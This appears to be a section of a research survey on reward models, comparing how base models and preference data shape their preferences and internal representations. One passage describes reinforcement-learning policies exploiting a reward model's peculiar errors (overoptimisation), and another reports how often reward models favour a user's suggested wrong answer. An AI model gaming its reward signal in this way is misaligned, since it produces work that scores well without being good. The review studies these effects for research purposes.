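### Testing models where they disagree

If tuning for benchmarks makes models look better than they are, new prompts should reorder them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, ran such a test on ten released reward models, four of which had also been in the token study. They rewrote prompts from six existing benchmarks to make them new and harder, and drew responses from a pool of twenty language models. For each pair of reward models $A$ and $B$, they selected the ten cases with the largest value of

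$$\big|[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)]-[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\big|$$

where $s$ is a model's score after rescaling to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better.

The order changed a lot. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2's table of top models with 84.1, came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its cases. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, came first with 91.6% agreement. Agreement averaged almost exactly 50% across the ten models, as it would if the two reward models had chosen opposite responses in every selected case.

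This fits the idea that benchmark scores overstate how well some models generalise, but the method may also favour certain models. If a model gives a few extreme scores, rescaling shrinks all its other score gaps. The selected cases would then be mostly those where the other model is very confident, and therefore more likely to be right. The test also depends on a single judge. Because it selects the largest disagreements, it can't show how often two models disagree on ordinary responses.

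Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, offer some evidence for the more optimistic reading. They built a quite different kind of reward, in which a language model grades each response on 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and the score is a weighted sum of the grades. They fitted the weights to rankings the same model produced when given the constitution, and compared this reward with five released reward models.

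On responses that varied in helpfulness and harmfulness, the new reward agreed with the released models about as often as those models agreed with each other. This held when Gemma 3 or Qwen3 did the grading, but agreement was lower with GPT-OSS. The new reward uses no human preference labels, so this agreement suggests that the models share more than the quirks of one dataset. But harmful and harmless responses are relatively easy to tell apart, and agreement was lower on the other evaluations, which covered political questions, sycophancy and demographic bias. Three of the five released models also belong to one Skywork series built on Llama.

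### A lean towards the family's own writing

Reward models may also disagree because each favours text that resembles its base model's output. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They ranked the responses to each prompt by each reward model's scores, then calculated each language model's average rank under each reward model.

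Some of the eight language models may write better than others, but the comparison allows for this because all the reward models scored the same responses. If Qwen's answers are good, every reward model should rank them highly, so only an extra boost from the Qwen-based reward models would indicate a bias toward Qwen. Malik and colleagues found a slight but statistically significant boost of this kind for all three families.

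The lean towards the base model's writing remained when they separated the reward models by preference data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also ranked Tulu's responses higher than models trained on Skywork's data did, which makes sense because the Tulu data include responses written by a Tulu model.

The Tulu result also shows that pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model, yet reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama did.

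Language models that judge responses by choosing between them directly, instead of scoring them through a reward head, don't show such a consistent bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own responses, 9 marked them down and 3 showed no measurable bias either way.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between pairs of descriptions of products, research papers and films, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true preference for its own text could be zero or a few points.

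The five models' shared preference was much stronger. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The five models were not reward models, but the pattern resembles the one on EloEverything, where the models also had more in common with each other than with people.

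## Experiments that change the base model or the preference data

If two reward models are trained the same way on the same preferences but start from different base models, any consistent difference between them must come from the base models. Christian and colleagues trained such models in 2026. They first needed a better measure than the correlation between two rankings, which doesn't show where the rankings differ.

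### Words for achievement and words for relationships

Their measure comes from psychology, which groups many human concerns under two headings, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with other people and includes "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have compiled and validated a list of words for each. A second dictionary sorts words by five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

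Christian and colleagues retested the ten Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from their earlier token search. They used 54 prompts with slightly different wordings, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. Each model scored 263 words related to agency and communion and 2,040 moral words as answers, and the researchers compared the median rank of each category.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests that the models weren't simply giving high scores to certain words, since they would then have done so under both kinds of prompt.

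The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the two families' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the results follow a normal distribution, a random result from the family with the higher average beats one from the other family about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see among the highest scores. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten best answers included five communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", and no agency words, such as "freedom" and "opportunity". A Llama-based model's ten best included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

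The results for moral words were less consistent. Under the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed under the negative prompts. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as answers to both "best" and "worst". A general tendency to give those words high scores would explain this better than a simple preference for authority.

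Using 54 prompts makes the averages more precise, but the ten models are the same, so the survey alone still can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size.

### The same difference before any preference training

If the base models are responsible for the difference, it should already exist in them. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Under positive prompts, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher than Gemma did and the communion nouns lower. Negative prompts reversed both differences. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

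They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward function. Solving the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty for the reward instead gives

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two language models and $C(x)$ is the usual constant for each prompt. This implicit reward is the one that would turn the first model into the second if reinforcement learning reached its optimum. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it is high for words that Llama makes more probable than Gemma does.

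The raw ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a stray symbol has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama, its log-ratio is 9.2. A word to which Gemma gives 5% and Llama 40% gets only 2.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{MWLR}=\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

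Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second models. The word now scores 0.47 and the symbol scores almost zero.

To check that this score detects real changes in values, they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma toward authoritarian values, using 360 examples that named one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", as the best thing in the world. When they compared the original and fine-tuned models on nine prompts held out from this training, the score ranked all ten words at the top. Several rival formulas, including the raw log-ratio, did worse.

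For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring of 85,517 shared tokens was "Freedom", at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, above only a formatting mark for bold type. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always in the bottom two.

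The gap between the two words widened as the models grew, with one exception. This may not count against the idea that larger base models converge, because the score depends on confidence as well as preference. A model that became more certain of the same favourite word would widen the gap without changing its order of preference. In the comparison with Gemma 2 27B, "Love" scored −0.64 and nearly every other token on Gemma's side scored close to zero, which suggests that the larger model puts almost all its probability on one answer.

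The reward models show the same pattern as these probabilities, but they can't inherit the probabilities directly, because the reward head replaces the layer that computes them. Christian and colleagues leave open how the preference gets from the word probabilities to the reward models.

### Identical preferences, different starting points

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same learning rate and two passes through the data. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. One pair of models was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, which doesn't overlap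 with Skywork.

In the Skywork run, the gap between the models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. At 16 pairs per step, one pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had trained on every pair.

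The gap narrowed because both models shifted. Between the first and last checkpoints, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "compromises", "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". This would be expected if the preference data favoured some balance between the two.

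The models' highest-scoring tokens still had little in common. Christian and colleagues also trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the table lists the top five tokens for each of the three models on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, with repeated spellings merged.

| Base model | Top tokens after 1,000 steps | Top tokens after 9,578 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | sonder, starlight, stardust | wonder, sonder, possibility |
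| Llama 3.2 3B | imagination, curiosity, unlimited, satisfying | groot, LOVE, .SUCCESS, LIFE, imagination |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instruction, Giving, Learning, Information, Understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, Create, Learning, help, Creators |

After identical training, no token appears in more than one model's final list. The Qwen-based model's top-ranked token is a fragment of "merchantability", a word common in software licences.

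Christian and colleagues also plotted Kendall's tau between each model's token ranking during training and its final ranking. By step 4,000, tau was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the other two, so about 87.5% and 92.5% of token pairs were already in their final order. These figures measure how quickly each model settled, not whether the models came closer to each other, and the study gives no tau between models with different bases. Its evidence on convergence covers only two categories of words, and the rest of the vocabulary could have behaved differently.

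More preference data reduced the final gap. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. This is slightly puzzling because the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking after about 50,000 to 60,000 pairs. Every Unified Feedback run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps. If the learning rate fell over each run, as is common, a longer run would also have left more time for large changes while the rate was still high.

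With Qwen, however, whose reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, the gap didn't narrow at all during the Skywork run and may have widened. It remained open with both other base models after more than 100,000 pairs. Among released models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based model from the GRM ("Generalizable Reward Models") series still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs.

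### Slow convergence or a lasting imprint

Preference training may have a common target that these runs ended too early to reach. The early narrowing of the gap, the movement from both sides and the benefit of more data all favour this explanation. Alternatively, pretraining may have a lasting effect that preference training can reduce but not remove. The plateau favours this explanation, as do the Qwen results, because the gap there stayed the same or widened, and even slow convergence would have narrowed it.

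The GRM result is weaker evidence of an imprint than the number of pairs suggests. The developers kept the base model's language head and added a penalty to preserve its ability to generate text. That penalty discourages changes to the hidden states, so these models should keep more of their base than ordinary reward models do, as Christian and colleagues also point out. Low-rank adaptation may have had a similar but milder effect in their own runs, because it restricts how the weights can change.

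A third explanation fits the theory of underspecification better than the first two. Preference datasets consist mostly of whole responses to practical requests, and very few comparisons bear on whether freedom is greater than love. Where the data don't constrain the answer, each reward model may keep its base model's preference. More data of the same kind would then close the gap only slowly, but a few comparisons that directly address the question might close it at once.

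The authoritarian Gemma gives this idea some support. Training on 360 examples was enough to change what the model named as the best thing in the world, although it took 50 passes and a learning rate twenty times higher than in the reward-model runs. The result may not carry over to reward models, because this Gemma was a language model learning from direct examples. Repeating the reward-model experiment with a few hundred one-word comparisons mixed into the Skywork data would test this with little extra work.

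Christian and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the gap would vary between runs. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned language models repeatedly with different seeds and measured cognitive biases like those found in people. For some biases, scores were near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others, but the averages over seeds closely tracked the biases of the original fine-tuned models. A small difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance. The agency and communion difference is harder to attribute to chance, because it appears in the same direction in the released models, the base models and the new runs.

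Policies produced by preference training show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies using all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. They tested each policy on situations that call for tact. In one, a speaker who would give a friend's cake a certain number of stars has to choose one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", to describe it.

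The researchers analysed the choices with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that the speaker chooses a phrase $u$ by its total utility,

$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

where the three terms stand for telling the listener the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The weights $\omega$ are estimates of how much each goal matters to the speaker.

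The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of preference training. As expected, UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, while HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But the Qwen policies kept a higher weight on information than the Llama policies whichever dataset they were trained on. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the data alter the trajectory set by the base model but do not make the two base models converge.

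The balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project did converge under the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. On a scale where 1 is all honesty, all four policies ended near 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, the Qwen policies went almost to 1 and the Llama policies stayed lower. The PPO policies may have converged because they were all trained with the same reward model, ArmoRM. If so, a shared reward model can reduce differences between policies on some traits, but only by moving them toward its own balance, which may itself depend on the base model it was trained from.

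The imprint may come as much from instruction tuning as from pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed through each stage after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, generally set those values, and later preference optimisation rarely changed them much. Most reward models start from instruction-tuned models, so a "base model effect" usually combines the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. For agency and communion, however, the purely pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differ, so at least some of the effect predates instruction tuning.

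### Two halves of one dataset

The reverse experiment keeps the base model and changes the preferences. The smallest such change is to train each reward model on a different random sample of the same set of comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to look for overoptimisation without paying for new human judgements. They split the comparisons in half, trained policies against reward models from one half, and used reward models from the other half only to evaluate those policies.

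They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a single 52-billion-parameter reward model trained policies of every size. In the other, each policy learnt from a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes evaluated every policy throughout training. In every case, the reward models from the two halves gave closely matching scores at first, but later the evaluating model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

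Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the first reward model scores highly, and some of these score highly only because of errors peculiar to that model. A second model with different errors will score the same responses lower even if the two models are equally good, so the separation doesn't mean that they disagreed more about responses in general. The experiment also can't show that the sample of preferences alone caused those errors, because the two models saw their data in a different order too. In the seed experiments, such a change was enough to alter which response won. The two models might also share errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

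Later researchers repeated the test with best-of-n selection, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) describes pairs of reward models trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One model of each pair picked the best of n responses, with n as high as 256, and both scored the choice. For ordinary reward models, the gap between the two scores grew with n. The gap stayed much smaller for a design in which a language model grades each response on several qualities and preference training fits only 14 coefficients for combining the grades. With so few coefficients to fit, a different sample of preferences can't change the result much. But both models in such a pair rely on the same grades, so an error in the grading would affect them equally.

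How much the sample matters also depends on the dataset. In the same kind of test, *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that reward models trained on separate parts of HH-RLHF diverged only at high values of n. With SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, they began to diverge at about four responses. Reddit votes reflect timing and visibility as well as quality, so two samples may have less in common for a model to learn.

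### When the base matters more and when the data do

Christian and colleagues measured similar differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models whether they were trained on the Skywork or the Unified Feedback dataset, given similar amounts of data. On this measure, the base model mattered more than the source of the preferences.

The effects on accuracy are more mixed. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the Skywork data, the Tulu data and both together. The Skywork data helped most with safety and keeping answers on topic, the Tulu data helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every base model. In mathematics, however, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models, in line with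 Qwen's own strength in the subject. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that a better choice of base model could improve performance by up to 14% over the most common choice.

A reward model can learn from preference data that people like polite or concise answers, but it can learn little mathematics that way. It must already have mathematical ability to identify the better answer. Some convergence between reward models might therefore come from base models getting better at the same subjects. Two models that can both check proofs will agree on which proof is correct, even if they score freedom and love differently.

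*One Bias After Another* tested reward models for specific faults, and its selection of models allows a rough comparison of the influence of the base model with that of the preference data. Three of the models came from Skywork's second series, which applied one training pipeline to different base models. Another, trained by Malik and colleagues, has the same Llama 3.1 8B base as one of the Skywork models but different data and a different training recipe. In the sycophancy test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. In the confidence test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured whether the level that each reward model scored highest tracked its ability to identify the correct answer.

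| Reward model | Agreed with the user's wrong answer | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 0.07 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.27 |

Switching the base from Llama to Qwen at the same size changed the sycophancy rate by 7 percentage points, while changing the data and recipe on the Llama base changed it by 27. For confidence, the base had the larger effect, with a difference of 0.17 between bases and 0.08 between recipes. These are single released models, and each answered a different set of questions in the sycophancy test, so the exact effect sizes don't mean much. But the results make it unlikely that either influence has the larger effect on every measure.

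Differences in ancestry can also matter more during reinforcement learning than benchmarks suggest. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the score on RewardBench 2 and performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Reward models built on Llama Instruct, a close relative of Tulu, did much worse, and some with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Training the reward model only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used for the policy, also hurt the results, though less. So two reward models may be nearly interchangeable for picking the best of 16 responses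 but poor substitutes for each other in reinforcement learning.

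## What has been measured inside reward models

Few studies have compared the hidden states of different reward models. Most studies look inside one reward model at a time or compare it with the base model it came from.

### Where in the network a preference forms

The reward head, with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$, turns the last hidden state into the score $r=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$. That hidden state is a running total. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately, and both add their output to the total. Researchers can therefore stop after any layer $\ell$, apply the head to the total so far, and compute how far apart two responses are at that point:

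$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x,y^{+})-\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(x,y^{-})\big)$$

If this gap is 0.2 after layer 16 and 6 after layer 32, almost all of the preference along $\mathbf{w}$ appears in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still distinguish the two responses along some other direction, so a gap near zero doesn't mean the information is missing.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this method to two released 32-layer models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. The table gives the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final value, as a fraction of the network's total depth, with standard deviations across pairs.

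| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Preferences typically form around layer 29 in the Skywork model and between layers 20 and 25 in ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which combines scores for several qualities.

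That design also makes the measurement less reliable. ArmoRM has no single $\mathbf{w}$, so Nadaf averaged the directions for its 19 qualities, which only approximates how the model computes its score. Small final gaps could also distort the measurement. When the final gap is close to zero, a minor fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it, making the preference seem to form early. ArmoRM's results fit this explanation. Its average final gap was 0.10 on safety pairs, 0.08 on helpfulness, 0.05 on verbosity and 0.02 on correctness, and the measured depth falls in the same order.

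Nadaf also compared how the gap grows from layer to layer in the two models. Their curves had a correlation of 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Each figure comes from one representative pair, and Nadaf offers them as a reason for a larger study rather than as a general result.

Even on many pairs, correlations of this size would be weak evidence of similarity, because any two curves that start near zero and end high will correlate. Suppose the gap grows steadily through the whole network in one model, while in another it stays at zero for the first 60% of the layers and then climbs steadily. These curves have a correlation of about 0.83, although the first reaches half its final value 50% of the way through the network and the second 80% of the way through.

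### Which parts of the network contribute

Since the hidden state is a sum, the score also splits exactly into contributions from each sublayer, the initial token embedding and the constant. Nadaf calculated these contributions for all 64 sublayers. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness.

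The list of top contributors changed more with the kind of pair in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model. Nadaf measured this by Jaccard overlap, the number of sublayers on both lists divided by the number on either. In the Skywork model, the overlap between any two kinds of pair was at least 0.82, so lists of ten shared at least nine sublayers. In ArmoRM it ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared sublayers. These figures compare lists within each model and don't measure whether the two models rely on the same sublayers.

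A large contribution also doesn't mean that the score depends on that sublayer. Nadaf tested this with activation patching, which replaces a sublayer's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and records how much the score changes. Across the 64 sublayers, the Spearman correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, over three pairs per model.

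On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed the most, at 5.60 points of reward, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31, because every later layer builds on its output. Nadaf suggests that patching late MLPs has little effect because parallel paths compensate. Compensation can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, since no layer comes after it. The last MLP may contribute about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would change little.

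The last MLP's prominence in both models is poor evidence that they compute preferences in the same way. Showing that they do would require patching many pairs in both models, and a full set of patches took about 30 minutes per pair.

Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, and measured the cosine between each direction and $\mathbf{w}$. In the Skywork model, the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.34. In ArmoRM, none exceeded 0.08, and the cosine for verbosity was −0.05. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, but both had positive cosines in the Skywork model, at 0.26 and 0.25. The extracted directions may therefore share something besides the concepts they are named after.

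These results are weak evidence of convergence because any similarity between the two models could date from before preference training. Both come from the Llama 3 family, so they started with the same architecture and closely related pretraining, and Nadaf does not report the same measurements for the base models.

### Similar changes from different lessons

Reward models with different base models can change in similar ways for reasons unrelated to what they learn. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two released Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B, using 1,000 preference pairs per run. In some runs, the labels favoured harmful medical or financial advice over sound advice. In a control run, both responses in each pair gave sound medical advice and the labels favoured the politer one.

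The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful responses. They computed the cosine between the two hidden states at the last token for each pair, then averaged the cosines across all pairs and converted the average to an angle.

| | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.6° | 31.3° |
| After training on harmful advice | 3.5° | 8–12° |
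| After training on politeness | 4.0° | 8° |

The angle shrank in both models, and it shrank about as much when the labels had nothing to do with harm. Puri and Prakash conclude that the narrow fine-tuning procedure causes the shrinkage. The angle also shrank when they trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation. It shrank much less when they averaged the hidden states over the whole response, from 28.8° to 22.5° in the Llama-based model.

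Training the reward model on the harmful pairs shrank the angle, but when Puri and Prakash used direct preference optimisation to train the ordinary Llama language model on the same pairs, the angle grew from 19° to between 51° and 56°. This supports the view that the training method determines much of the geometry. The reward model's training also included a small penalty to keep scores centred near zero, which may have contributed to the shrinkage.

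Only the small remaining difference between the angles for sound and harmful advice shows what the models learnt. In the original Llama-based model, the average hidden state for sound advice was 14.9° closer to the direction of the reward head than the average for harmful advice. After the politeness training, it was still 1.2° closer. After training on harmful advice, the average for harmful advice was 1.1° to 1.4° closer. The politeness-trained and harm-trained models have almost the same angle in the table, yet they rank most of the test pairs in opposite order.

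The two original models come from one developer, and most configurations had a single run, so reward models in general might not show the same compression. The experiment still shows that a procedure can easily produce the same geometric change in models with different bases.

The reward head's random starting weights may also cause such changes. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which introduced the GRM series, notes that early gradients from a random head can distort the features the base model learnt in pretraining. This wouldn't explain the compression Puri and Prakash found, because their reward models already had trained heads, which barely changed during fine-tuning.

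### How far preference training moves a model from its base

If each preference dataset shifts hidden states towards its own peculiarities, reward models trained on different datasets should diverge even when they share a base model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, proposed that something similar happens in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. In one setting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learnt from preference pairs labelled by a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

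To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,D$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of its base model, measured on the response tokens in the last layer. The table gives the accuracy of the larger Llama model after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

| Test dataset | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
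|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 71.8% |

Le and colleagues also measured CKA between the trained models and their base. The models drifted most in the middle and final layers, and the penalty generally reduced this drift. The most accurate model used the weakest of the three penalty strengths they tried and was not the one that stayed closest to its base, so some drift seems to be useful.

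The penalty also made human preferences easier to predict from the models' hidden states. The researchers froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier to its hidden states, using the correct HelpSteer3 labels. Training the model with the penalty raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on Anthropic's data.

These results fit the idea that unrestricted training pulls hidden states towards features specific to the source dataset, but they don't establish it. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues say they haven't shown that drift is the only cause of poor transfer. Even with the penalty, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's data did worse than the weak model that had labelled its training pairs. Large models trained on correct labels were also, on average, 5.2 points less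 accurate on other datasets than models trained directly on those datasets.

Le and colleagues compared each reward model only with its own base, and these comparisons also don't show how far apart two reward models are. A reward model with a CKA of 0.9 to its base has moved by an angle of about 26°. The CKA between two such models with the same base could be anywhere from 0.62, if they moved in opposite directions, to 1, if they moved in exactly the same way.

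### What probes and features reveal

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen hidden states to test what information they contain. Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark of probing tasks for six qualities of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is linear and uses the same input as the reward head, the last hidden state.

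In the easier version, which has two labels per quality, GPM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6%, while its baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 75.2%. The difference was greatest for harmlessness, at 90.9% compared with 80.4%. If the baseline is the ordinary language model, most of the information was present before preference training. But the paper is inconsistent about this, because its tables name ordinary released language models, while its text describes the baselines as trained on preference data.

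The probe results also look suspiciously similar across reward models. Five reward models, with bases that include Llama, Mistral and Gemma, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. A 13-billion-parameter reward model and a 2-billion-parameter one both scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. This would happen if the probes had learnt only to give the most common label every time, in which case their accuracy would reflect only how common that label is in the test set.

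Accurate probes alone would not show whether reward models converge on similar internal representations. Researchers fit a new probe to each model, so probes for correctness can be equally accurate on two models that represent it in unrelated directions. A probe can also detect information that the reward head doesn't use.

Sparse autoencoders give more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Many features are active on one recognisable kind of text, so researchers can name them.

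Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, around such a dictionary. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, before any preference training. They then removed the later layers and attached a reward head directly to the features, so that the score is

$$r=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

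where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which only 192 are active at once.

After training on Skywork's preference pairs, the reward model gave positive weights to a feature for calculations and programming and to one for ethical considerations, and negative weights to features for offensive language and for harmful advice. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions after reading passages that activated each feature. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained dictionary with a random layer of the same size, the model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. This suggests that the reward model benefits from distinctions the language model had already learnt.

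Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, worked in the other order. They first trained reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, and then fitted sparse autoencoders to the hidden states. To find features related to safety, they scored each one by

$$s_i=\frac{a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}}{a_i^{+}+a_i^{-}+C}$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the feature's total activity on the preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They kept 32 features that GPT-4o also rated as strongly related to safety.

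The top feature scored 0.59, so it was much more active on preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it responds to any mention of such harm, including in a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. SARM's feature for harmful advice, by contrast, lowers the reward. The two features may respond to different things, so matching them by their descriptions could wrongly suggest that the reward models share a concept.

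Neither study's main experiments match features in one reward model with features in another, and all the reward models involved are derived from Llama. Matching features properly would require comparing their activations on the same texts. It would also require comparing two autoencoders trained on the same reward model, because differences between autoencoders could otherwise be mistaken for differences between reward models.

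### A comparison between base models

No study found so far computes CKA, neighbour overlap or a linear map between the hidden states of reward models built on different base models, though one may exist. The similarity analysis by Christian and colleagues comes closest, but it compares the scores models give to tokens rather than hidden states.

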